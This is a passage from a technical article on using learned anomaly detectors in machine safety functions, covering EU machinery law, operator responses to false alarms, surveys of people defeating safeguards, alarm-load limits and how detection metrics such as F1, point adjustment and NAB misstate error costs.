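- They may share a brake, valve or power supply, whose failure defeats them both.
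- Every false alarm from the learned detector still stops the machine. The conventional function cannot prevent this, since it can only request a stop as well.
- The plant may come to rely on the detector and neglect the conventional function.

The arrangement is therefore a good default for a screwdriving robot with an empty gripper, but a poor one for a walking robot or the separator valve, where an unnecessary stop can cause an accident.

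### Standards and EU law in late 2026

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it informs designers but sets no requirements. Its successor is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked applications, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The European standards body CEN's guidance on machine learning in machinery (2022) excludes AI in safety-related sensors and control systems.

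The main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A detector that stops a robot to protect someone's hand performs a safety function, but one that only protects plastic housings generally does not.

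A European Union regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", as well as such systems built into a machine. The preamble gives their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as the reasons. It exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

It is unclear whether a typical anomaly detector needs the stricter assessment. An autoencoder learns from data before installation, but its weights may never change afterwards. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that this learning has already shaped its behaviour, so most components based on machine learning will probably need the stricter assessment. A manufacturer could reply that a model with fixed weights can no longer learn or evolve. The European Commission is preparing a guide that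 may settle the question. As of November 2026, the guide's editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from the compliance-software company IBF Solutions.

Several of the regulation's design rules bear directly on detectors:

- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A learned detector therefore may not cancel a stop, although the rule is less clear about a vote taken before the command.
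- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This restricts self-adjusting thresholds and threshold sliders in safety functions.
- Restarting after a stop normally takes a deliberate human action. A machine in automatic mode may restart itself if this creates no hazard, which can make a false stop much cheaper.
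- Self-evolving machines with some autonomy must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that these records last a year.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the general EU law on AI, applies to machinery. The Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French organisation for occupational safety, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation do not yet exist. Until they do, manufacturers may use relevant AI Act standards to show compliance.

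The same amendment narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or automation does not qualify, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. On a plain reading, a false alarm could be such a malfunction. For example, a detector meant only to find bad screws may count as a safety component if a false alarm can stop a robot and make it drop a heavy part on someone.

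## How people respond to false alarms

After a false stop, somebody usually has to restart the machine. They may look for a fault first, restart without looking, or disconnect the detector to keep the line running. In the last two cases, a real fault can cause damage even though the detector can recognise it.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set safety alarms to very low thresholds so that the alarms miss few critical events. Operators then get frequent false alarms, trust the system less, and may respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

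### A simple model of effective detection

Let *D* be the detection rate, as before, and *a* the share of alarms that people act on. Then

effective detection rate = *D* × *a*.

Lowering the threshold raises *D*, but it also adds false alarms, which can reduce *a*. Suppose that *a* falls by half a percentage point for each false alarm per shift in the screwdriving cell. This rate is invented. The table adds a third setting, C, which has a higher threshold than A, detects 80% of faults, and raises false alarms on 0.2% of normal cycles.

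| Setting | Detection rate | False alarms per shift | Alarms acted on | Effective detection rate | Faults missed per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 2 | 99% | 79.2% | 42 |
| A | 90% | 10 | 95% | 85.5% | 29 |
| B | 98% | 50 | 75% | 73.5% | 53 |

Setting B detects the most faults, but people act on the fewest faults under it. If they acted on every alarm, B would miss only 4 faults per 100 shifts. At 40,000 euros per missed fault, the response rates in the table reverse the earlier cost ranking. B costs about 22,700 euros a shift and A about 12,000, even if ignoring a false alarm costs nothing.

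The exact rate of decline matters less when detection has little room to improve. A detector that already catches 90% of faults can catch at most a ninth more. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of alarms people act on by more than a tenth, lowering the threshold can't make up for the loss. In the cell, B protects better than A only if people still act on at least 87% of its alarms.

The same formula applies when operators switch the detector off. If they do this for one shift in four at setting B but check every alarm the rest of the time, the effective detection rate is again 98% × 75%, or 73.5%.

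In the model, people ignore real and false alarms at the same rate. If they can tell the two apart, for example by looking at the torque curve, *a* should be the share of *real* alarms they act on, which may stay high even if they dismiss most false ones. Experiments give some idea of how well people can tell real alarms from false ones.

### An experiment with 32 students

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. When the gauge left its permitted range, the students had to press a key. After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

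One group of eight students worked without help. Three other groups of eight each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one raised 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. They later excluded one student for very poor tracking, from the group whose aid missed failures.

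| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms the students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Average response time to those failures | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The time for the group without an aid is for equivalent failures. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination.)

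The false alarms hardly changed how many real alarms the students acted on, but the students took about four times as long to respond as with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before answering. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms. This group was slower and worse at discrimination than the students who had no aid.

The misses did less harm because the students caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. Together, the students and the aid caught about 96% of all failures. This depended on the students being able to see the gauge, and an operator who cannot see inside a housing cannot catch missed faults this way.

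For a machine, the 1.3-second delay may be the most important result. It doesn't matter for a loose screw that will sit in the cell for another minute, but before a collision, as in the Tempe crash, it can use up the time left to act.

False alarms made up a smaller share of alarms in the experiment than in most factories. About 44% of the faulty aid's alarms were false, compared with 85% at setting A and 96% at setting B, where real faults are rare. The students also worked for less than an hour, with failures in half the trials, so the experiment cannot show how people respond after months of mostly false alarms.

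### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when none sounds. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people respond less to alarms and rely less on the aid when it was silent. To measure reliance, they recorded students' joystick errors before any failure or alarm had occurred in a trial, when students who relied on the aid could have ignored the gauge. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but students with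 the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse than those with the perfect aid. The false alarms had apparently led them to keep checking the gauge even when the aid was silent.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found similar effects in simulated drone flights. Eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the gauges and away from other tasks. Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern of effects on compliance and reliance in 2011. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 cockpit study, Wickens and Colcombe found that more false alerts lowered pilots' compliance while their performance on the other task improved. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm the operator's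 other tasks.

Driving studies disagree about how quickly compliance falls. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested how soon drivers moved over for an approaching emergency vehicle. Drivers who had received only true alarms in two earlier events moved over faster than those who had received one or two false alarms, and the number of false alarms made no difference. This suggests a sharp early drop rather than the steady decline in the table above, although two events are too few to establish the shape. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

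The best evidence against a strong effect of false alarms comes from professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from five control facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft came too close no more often there than at other facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

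Five facilities are a small sample for finding a trend. The controllers were also watching the same traffic on their own displays, so they could judge an alert quickly and did not depend on it to notice a conflict. A technician who has to open a robot cell and inspect a screw has a much stronger reason to skip the check.

A low response rate is also hard to interpret. Controllers did not respond to most of the alerts in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were unnecessary. The estimate relied partly on whether controllers responded, so it cannot also show whether they were ignoring real dangers.

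Some hospital staff, exhausted by earlier experience with alarms, have deliberately disabled or avoided them rather than just ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports this in its review of 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed.

### Automatic resets

People can also program a controller to ignore an alarm. Universal Robots' arms make a protective stop when they hit something or cannot follow the planned movement. In *Ignoring Robot Stops*, the company says that a person must always find the cause and then reset the stop deliberately. An automatic reset voids the warranty. It also hides the fault, as does a manual reset made without investigating.

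Universal Robots considers any application that produces daily protective stops to be badly designed. In its view, a stop without a collision may not be a false alarm, because it can mean that the robot is working too close to its limits. The remedy is then to reduce the robot's acceleration or otherwise lighten its load.

Most learned detectors would fail that test. Setting A produces ten false stops a shift, and getting below one would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% of normal cycles. If the cell's controller cleared all of setting A's stops after a short pause, the log would contain about twelve harmless-looking pauses a shift. Nearly two of them would be real faults, and the robot would have carried on working despite them.

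An automatic restart can still be reasonable for a stop that protects only the product, provided the controller first runs a check that can find the fault. For example, it could retry a stuck cable while measuring the insertion force, rather than just wait 30 seconds. The controller should also record each restart so that engineers can see when the same station keeps stopping.

### How often people defeat safeguards

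The largest surveys of disabled safeguards come from Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is now called DGUV. The surveys cover guards, door switches, light barriers and other safeguards, not anomaly detectors.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people, mostly safety inspectors and company safety specialists, estimated how common bypassing was. The resulting figure of 37% refers to protective devices, although a DGUV press release applied it to stationary industrial machines. The original questionnaire asked what percentage of protective devices on machines people had defeated. The 940 respondents' answers averaged 14.1% for permanently defeated devices and 22.7% for temporarily defeated ones, which add up to about 37%. The figure is an average of widely varying opinions,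 not a count of defeated devices.

The later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, did ask about machines. Its 839 respondents, again mostly safety specialists, estimated between 2020 and 2022 that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news summary, reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeating safeguards.

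The 37% and 27% figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show an improvement. The 2006 study concerned metalworking, while the later one covered all sectors. In the later study, the figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57%) nevertheless believed that the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

### Why people defeat safeguards

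The 2006 respondents gave 1,605 reasons in their own words. The most common were saving time (22%), convenience (15%), and pressure of time or performance (14%), followed by poor ergonomics (11%) and making particular operating modes easier (10%). The report has no category for false stops, and neither survey asked about them, so neither gives a figure for how often they are the reason. Some may be counted under saving time or poor ergonomics. But a safeguard can also take up time when it works correctly, as when opening a guard door stops the machine.

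The researchers also examined 202 machines with defeated safeguards. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), the respondents rated obstruction of the view at 2.6 and process interruptions of any kind at 2.0. In 68 cases, people estimated how much longer clearing a fault would take with the safeguard working, and the average was 59%.

False stops may still contribute indirectly to people defeating safeguards. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often do so. Every false stop gives an operator a supposed fault to clear, and so another reason to defeat a safeguard to get into the machine faster.

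People who defeat a safeguard temporarily often leave it defeated. In the 2006 cases, defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and people could quickly undo it in about 90% of cases, but in 69% they left it defeated when the machine returned to automatic operation. The operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 out of 6, while the safety experts rated it at 4.2. In the effective-detection model, one frustrating shift can therefore reduce protection long after it ends.

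In companies where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Accidents caused by defeated safeguards had occurred in 36.8% of these companies and 17.9% of the others. The survey does not show how much of these differences tolerance caused.

In the survey, 15% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, compared with 45% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. A detector that rarely raises false alarms also gets in the operator's way less, which is encouraging for designers.

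### Limits on alarm load

Process plants have rules of thumb for how many alarms one operator can handle. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, both say that an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 puts the maximum manageable average at about two every ten minutes. Because averages can hide bursts, the standard also defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and sets a target of keeping floods to less than 1% of the time.

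These limits come from industrial experience and from the time an operator needs to notice an alarm, work out its cause and respond. They were not derived from experiments on when people stop responding, and the right limit depends on the process, the display and the operator's skill. The limits apply to all alarms, true or false, from everything the operator supervises.

One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour shift. A single screwdriving cell at setting B raises about 52, which exceeds one operator's allowance. At setting A, each cell raises about 12, so one operator could supervise four cells.

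If each check takes ten minutes, 48 alarms fill an eight-hour shift, and the operator has no time for anything else. Before choosing a threshold, a plant should multiply the number of alarms it expects by the time each check takes. If the total exceeds the time available, some alarms will go unchecked, however conscientious the operator is.

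## What common test scores hide about cost

An engineer who knows what each error costs still has to choose a detector, but published test results are rarely given in euros or alarms per shift. They usually report accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve. Each of these scores gives false alarms and missed faults some relative weight, often one that nobody chose deliberately.

### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the ROC curve

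Accuracy gives every error equal weight. Anyone who chooses a detector by its accuracy therefore assumes that a false alarm costs as much as a missed fault, and that faults are as common in the plant as in the test data.

F1 leaves out the normal cycles that pass quietly, which makes it more useful than accuracy when faults are rare. With *TP* for detected faults, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for missed faults,

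F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

The denominator is the number of alarms plus the number of real faults. One more alarm therefore adds 1 to the denominator. If the alarm has probability *q* of being real, it adds 2*q* to the numerator on average, so F1 rises only if *q* is greater than F1/2. The cost rule sets the limit for *q* at *C*<sub>FA</sub>/(*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>). The two limits agree when

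*C*<sub>miss</sub>/*C*<sub>FA</sub> = (2 − F1)/F1.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 therefore implies that a missed fault costs 1.5 times as much as a false alarm if that F1 is 0.8, and 9 times as much if it is 0.2. This means a missed fault counts for less as the detector improves. In the screwdriving cell, setting A has an F1 of 0.26 and setting B has an F1 of 0.07. These scores stay the same when the cost of a missed fault rises to 40,000 euros, even though B then becomes the cheaper setting.

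A weighted version, F<sub>β</sub>, multiplies the missed faults by β². By the same argument, the implied cost ratio is (1 + β² − F<sub>β</sub>)/F<sub>β</sub>, which equals β² only for a perfect detector. With β² = 100 and a score of 0.5, the ratio is 201.

The area under the ROC curve is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Most plants could not use a detector with a false-alarm rate above a few per cent, so most of the area comes from settings they would not choose. Suppose one detector catches 60% of faults with no false alarms and ranks the rest at random among normal readings. A second detector's detection rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% as its false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%. Both have an area of 0.8, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the first catches about 60% of faults and the second catches 2.5%.

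### A recording on which F1 and cost disagree

Suppose a 20-minute test recording has one reading a minute. One fault lasts from minute 4 to 11, and another from minute 16 to 17. Detector X alarms throughout the long fault and misses the short one. Detector Y alarms for only the first minute of each fault and raises one false alarm, in minute 14. A false stop costs 40 euros and a missed fault costs 4,000, as in the cell.

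| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty minutes flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Normal minutes flagged, out of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of errors on the recording (euros) | 4,000 | 40 |

X has a much higher F1 because F1 is calculated from individual minutes, and X flags more of them correctly. If the machine stops at the first alarm, the other seven flagged minutes of the long fault have no value.

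Half of this recording is faulty, so the last row does not give an expected cost. An eight-hour shift with two such faults has about 470 normal minutes, in which Y would raise about 47 false alarms. Y would cost about 1,900 euros a shift, and X would cost 4,000 euros because it misses one of the two faults. Y is still cheaper, but X would be cheaper if faults were rarer than about one a shift.

### How point adjustment rewards random alarms

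Many researchers adjust a detector's output before calculating F1. The procedure, called point adjustment, works as follows:

1. Mark each fault in the test data as a stretch of consecutive readings.
2. If the detector alarmed on any reading in a stretch, count every reading in that stretch as detected.
3. Leave the readings outside the faults unchanged.
4. Calculate F1 from the adjusted readings.

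*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that the adjustment is used because one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely reaction. In its worked example, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. In the 20-minute recording, it raises detector Y's F1 from 0.31 to 0.95, above X's 0.89, so the two detectors rank in the same order as they do by cost.

Point adjustment, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if at least one is flagged, can inflate scores when faults are long. Suppose 10% of readings are faulty, in stretches of 500, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. It has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>) of flagging at least one reading in a given fault. After adjustment, its detection rate is 99.3%, its precision is 92% and its F1 is 0.95, compared with an F1 of 0.02 without adjustment.

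Real benchmarks show the same effect. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues assigned random anomaly scores to SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, and got an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it.

Point adjustment counts a detected fault once for every reading it contains, but counts a false alarm only for the readings it flags. One lucky alarm in a 500-reading fault can therefore outweigh hundreds of isolated false alarms, each of which could stop a machine. The score is also the same whether the alarm comes on the fault's first reading or its last.

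*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score where one warning per fault is enough. This score combines the share of faults detected with the precision of the unadjusted readings. The random alarms described above score 0.18 on it instead of 0.95. Another variant counts a fault as detected only if an alarm comes within the fault's first *k* readings. With *k* = 10, the random alarms score 0.16. This variant suits a controller better, provided *k* is based on the time the machine needs to respond.

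### Scores for coverage and closeness

*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) introduced range-based scores, which treat each fault as an interval. The user decides how much credit a detector gets for detecting a fault at all, covering more of it, covering its early part, and avoiding several separate alarms during it. These choices can change which detector scores higher. If all the credit is for coverage, detector X scores 0.67 on the 20-minute recording and Y scores 0.43. If all the credit is for detecting the fault at all, X still scores 0.67 but Y scores 0.80. Coverage matters if the controller replaces a sensor reading for as long as the alarm lasts, but not if the first alarm stops the machine.

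Affiliation scores give credit for alarms close to a fault, so that small errors in the labelled start and end times have little effect on the score. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that an alarm pattern shifted by four times the typical fault length still reached at least 90% of the best real detector's affiliation score. An alarm that late would be of little use to a controller.

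### The Numenta benchmark's built-in prices

Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, present the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which puts explicit weights on false alarms and missed faults. Each fault has a window around its labelled time. The first alarm in the window earns credit, more if it comes early, and alarms outside the windows lose points. NAB rescales the total so that a perfect detector scores 100 and one that never alarms scores 0.

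*Change detection in complex dynamical systems using intrinsic phase and amplitude synchronization* (2017) gives the weights as 1 for a detection, 1 for a miss and 0.11 for a false alarm. A missed fault therefore incurs a penalty of 1 and loses the credit of up to 1 that a detection would have earned. Compared with an early detection, a miss lowers the score about 18 times as much as a false alarm far from any fault. Compared with a detection at the very end of the window, which earns nothing, it lowers the score about 9 times as much. Both ratios are well below the cell's ratio of 100.

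Lavin and Ahmad note that a missed fault in an expensive factory machine can halt production, while a false alarm may only require a technician to look at the data. The benchmark therefore has two other sets of weights, one with a larger penalty for false alarms and one with a larger penalty for misses. They call these weights "somewhat arbitrary", and the software lets users set their own.

Changing the weights does not change the timing rule. The windows in each file together cover 10% of its length. In a file of 10,000 five-minute readings with one fault, the window lasts three and a half days, centred on the labelled time. An alarm at the labelled time scores 0.85, one a day later scores about 0.5, and one a day earlier scores 0.96, whether it was a real warning or a lucky guess. This scoring may suit a slowly failing bearing, but it is useless for a robot that has 0.6 seconds to stop.

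### Two reviews of the metrics and a stress test

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, define nine properties that a score should have, prove which of 37 existing metrics have each one, and find that none has all nine. They assume that the labels are correct and that every alarm prompts an intervention, which fits a detector connected to a controller.

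| Property | Examples of metrics that have it |
|---|---|
| Detecting another fault raises the score | F1, point-adjusted F1, composite F-score, range-based recall |
| Repeated alarms during one fault lower it | None of the 37 |
| Flagging more normal readings lowers it, if the number of false alarms is the same | NAB, for some weights |
| More separate false alarms lower it | None of the 37 |
| The timing of false alarms makes no difference | F1, point-adjusted F1, composite F-score, range-based recall |
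| A false alarm lowers it, even if the detector covers more of a fault | Point-adjusted F1, composite F-score |
| Covering more of a fault raises it, if this adds no alarms | F1, range-based recall, range-based F1 |
| An earlier first alarm raises it | NAB, average alert delay |
| Moving flagged readings earlier within a fault raises it | Range-based recall |

Affiliation F1 has none of these properties. A metric lacks a property if even one counterexample exists, and that counterexample may be unusual. For example, F1 lacks the third property because a detector that catches nothing scores zero no matter how many normal readings it flags. The fourth property matters most for cost because each separate false alarm can cause a separate stop. None of the 37 metrics guarantees a better score for fewer separate false alarms.

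Wagner and colleagues propose two metrics. The first, LARM, has all nine properties, but it gives less than 1 point in total for detecting every fault and subtracts at least 2 for each false alarm. A detector that catches a hundred faults and raises one false alarm therefore scores below one that never raises an alarm, which is the wrong ranking for most machines.

The second metric, ALARM, has a more realistic setting called the alarm tolerance, *t*. It gives about one point for each detected fault and subtracts 1/*t* for each false alarm that does not touch a fault, so *t* works much like a cost ratio. Over 100 shifts of the screwdriving cell, the approximate scores are:

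| Alarm tolerance *t* | Never alarm | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the default) | 0 | −319 | −2,299 |
| 100 | 0 | 170 | 146 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 179 | 191 |

The rankings at 100 and 1,000 match the rankings by cost. At the default setting, the cell would do best without a detector. A plant using ALARM should therefore set *t* from its own costs.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than twenty metrics by purpose. It classes three as accounting for costs: NAB, precision among the *K* highest-scoring readings, and an F-score that counts all false alarms within one time window as a single error. "Cost" here mostly means the effort of checking alarms, and of the three, only NAB also lets the user weight missed faults separately.

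They also compared the scores of four real detectors with those of random predictions, on synthetic data and three public benchmarks.

| Metric | Real detectors, average | Random predictions, average |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
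| NAB, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

NAB scores hardly differed between the two groups. In the synthetic data, 5–20% of readings were anomalous, far more than in most factories, so the size of these gaps may be different in a real factory.

Lyu's stress test examined the effect of trying several random detectors and reporting only the best. A random detector succeeded if it reached 90% of the best score among six real ones. A single random attempt succeeded on at most 11% of 250 recordings under any of the newer metrics. With the best of 41 attempts, the share rose to 98% for affiliation F1 and 60% for the area under the ROC curve, but only 8% for the area under the precision–recall curve.

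Lyu recommends metrics based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried. Precision-based scores are harder to raise by luck because random alarms are right only as often as faults occur, but a plant still has to recalculate those scores for its own fault frequency.

### Benchmarks that price the errors

A few tests score detectors directly by cost. The truck maker Scania released data on air-pressure systems, which trucks use for braking and changing gear. Its scoring rule assigns a cost of 10 to a needless workshop check and 500 to a missed fault. Wheat and colleagues list the dataset as having 60,000 examples, about 2% of them faulty. If exactly 2% are faulty, never alarming costs 10 per truck and checking every truck costs 9.80, so a useful detector has to cost less than 9.80 per truck. In a fleet where only 0.2% of trucks have the fault, never alarming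 costs 1 per truck, and the same detector might not be worth using.

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) similarly suggests counting a missed collision as, for example, ten false alarms. It also weights each traffic situation by how often it occurs, to keep a test set full of near misses from skewing the score.

A fixed cost ratio makes results comparable, but it leaves out much of what determines a plant's costs. Scania's rule assigns 500 to a missed fault whether the truck breaks down in the depot or on a motorway, and 10 to an unnecessary check even if the workshop is full. It also gives no credit for a warning that comes early enough to plan the repair.

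The cost of a missed fault may also be hard to establish. *Enhancing Control System Resilience for Airborne Wind Energy Systems* (2020) considers tethered aircraft that generate electricity and use a predictor to trigger an emergency manoeuvre. The cost of a false alarm is the energy lost during the manoeuvre. The cost of a miss depends on downtime, repairs and materials, and no comprehensive model of these existed.

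### A procedure for reporting results

The following procedure gives a plant what it needs to apply its own costs:

1. **Fix the threshold before the test.** Many papers report the highest F1 over all thresholds, which Yang and colleagues describe as an upper limit under perfect tuning. Choose the threshold on separate data, and report every training run or their average, not the best one.
2. **Count events.** Each fault counts once, however long it lasts. Alarmed readings that would cause one stop count as one false alarm.
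3. **Give false alarms per hour of normal operation, and the detection delay.** Show how the delays vary as well as their average, and count an alarm after the deadline as a miss.
4. **Use the plant's fault frequency.** With *f* faults and *N* false alarms per hour, and *D* for the share of faults detected in time, the expected cost per hour is *f*(1 − *D*)*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *NC*<sub>FA</sub>.
5. **Plot the cost over a range of cost ratios.** Dividing that formula by *C*<sub>FA</sub> gives *N* + *f*(1 − *D*)*R*, where *R* is the cost ratio. Each detector is then a straight line, and the lowest line at any ratio is the cheapest choice.
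6. **Include "never alarm" and "always alarm" as baselines.** The first line starts at zero and rises fastest. The second is flat and very high.

Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, tested six detectors on IBM's cloud service over about 25,600 five-minute intervals, or 89 days, with 18 incidents. They ranked the detectors by NAB score and also published the counts. The results show what the last two steps add. The table shows three of the detectors with the baselines.

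| Detector | NAB score | Incidents caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 29.1 | 6 | 110 |
| Anomaly Transformer (improved) | 26.7 | 6 | 155 |
| GRU autoencoder (improved) | 21.3 | 5 | 66 |
| Never alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always alarm | – | 18 | about 25,600 |

TimesNet has the highest NAB score, but it catches just one more incident than the GRU autoencoder and raises 44 more false alarms. It is therefore cheaper only if a missed incident costs more than 44 false alarms. Never alarming is cheapest if a missed incident costs less than about 13 false alarms, and always alarming is cheapest if it costs more than about 2,100. The Anomaly Transformer ranks well above the GRU autoencoder on NAB, but it is never the cheapest choice because TimesNet catches as many incidents with fewer false alarms.

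Dhyani and Mukherjea also found that lowering the threshold could raise the NAB score while sharply increasing false alarms, so they chose a higher threshold. Simply maximising the score would have produced a detector that operators might well ignore.

These costs still come from recorded data, where an alarm doesn't affect what happens next. Engineers have to compare interventions from the same starting state to find out whether acting on the alarms lowers total cost.

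### How many faults a test needs

TimesNet's advantage over the GRU autoencoder comes from one incident. With 6 of 18 incidents caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 13% to 59%. The break-even ratio of 44 could easily be very different on another 89 days of data.

Even a perfect result on a small sample proves little. By the same reasoning as for calibration runs, a detector that catches all of *n* independent faults could still, at 95% confidence, have a missed-fault rate as high as

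*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If a test contains 40 faults and the detector misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate is 7.2%. With two faults a shift and a cost of 40,000 euros for each one missed, missed faults could therefore cost from nothing to about 5,800 euros a shift. The upper figure is more than the total cost of setting B, including false stops, at the same cost per missed fault.

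| Faults in the test | Missed | Highest plausible missed-fault rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 11.3% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |

Showing a missed-fault rate of at most 1% takes 299 faults with none missed, and the cell would need about 150 shifts to produce that many. If the detector misses one, the test needs 473 faults. The engineer should decide the number of faults in advance, because testing until the result looks good will give a misleading limit on the missed-fault rate.

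Staging faults is quicker, but repeating one fault 299 times gives little evidence about the others. If a test of 40 faults covers eight kinds, with five examples of each, a detector that catches all 40 could still miss up to 45% of any one kind. A plant that cares most about one dangerous fault should therefore use most of its test runs on that fault and report the upper limit on its miss rate separately.

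Wheat and colleagues avoided the shortage by simulating 40,000 test examples from known distributions, which let them measure error rates precisely and compare each detector with an ideal one. Researchers can use such simulations to study how detectors behave as faults become scarcer in the training data. But the faults in a real plant may look nothing like the simulated ones, so simulation cannot establish how often a given detector will miss them.

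## Testing whether acting on alarms pays

Testing whether responding to an alarm helps requires running the same moment at least twice, with the response and without it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this for *RESCUE* (2026) in simulation, where researchers can reset a robot to exactly the same state as often as necessary.

### Restarting from saved moments

They tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>, which control a robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a collection of simulated handling jobs, and from LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. A run failed if the robot had not finished within 220 steps.

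During each run, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored these states and tried two responses:

- **Continue:** the model carries on as before.
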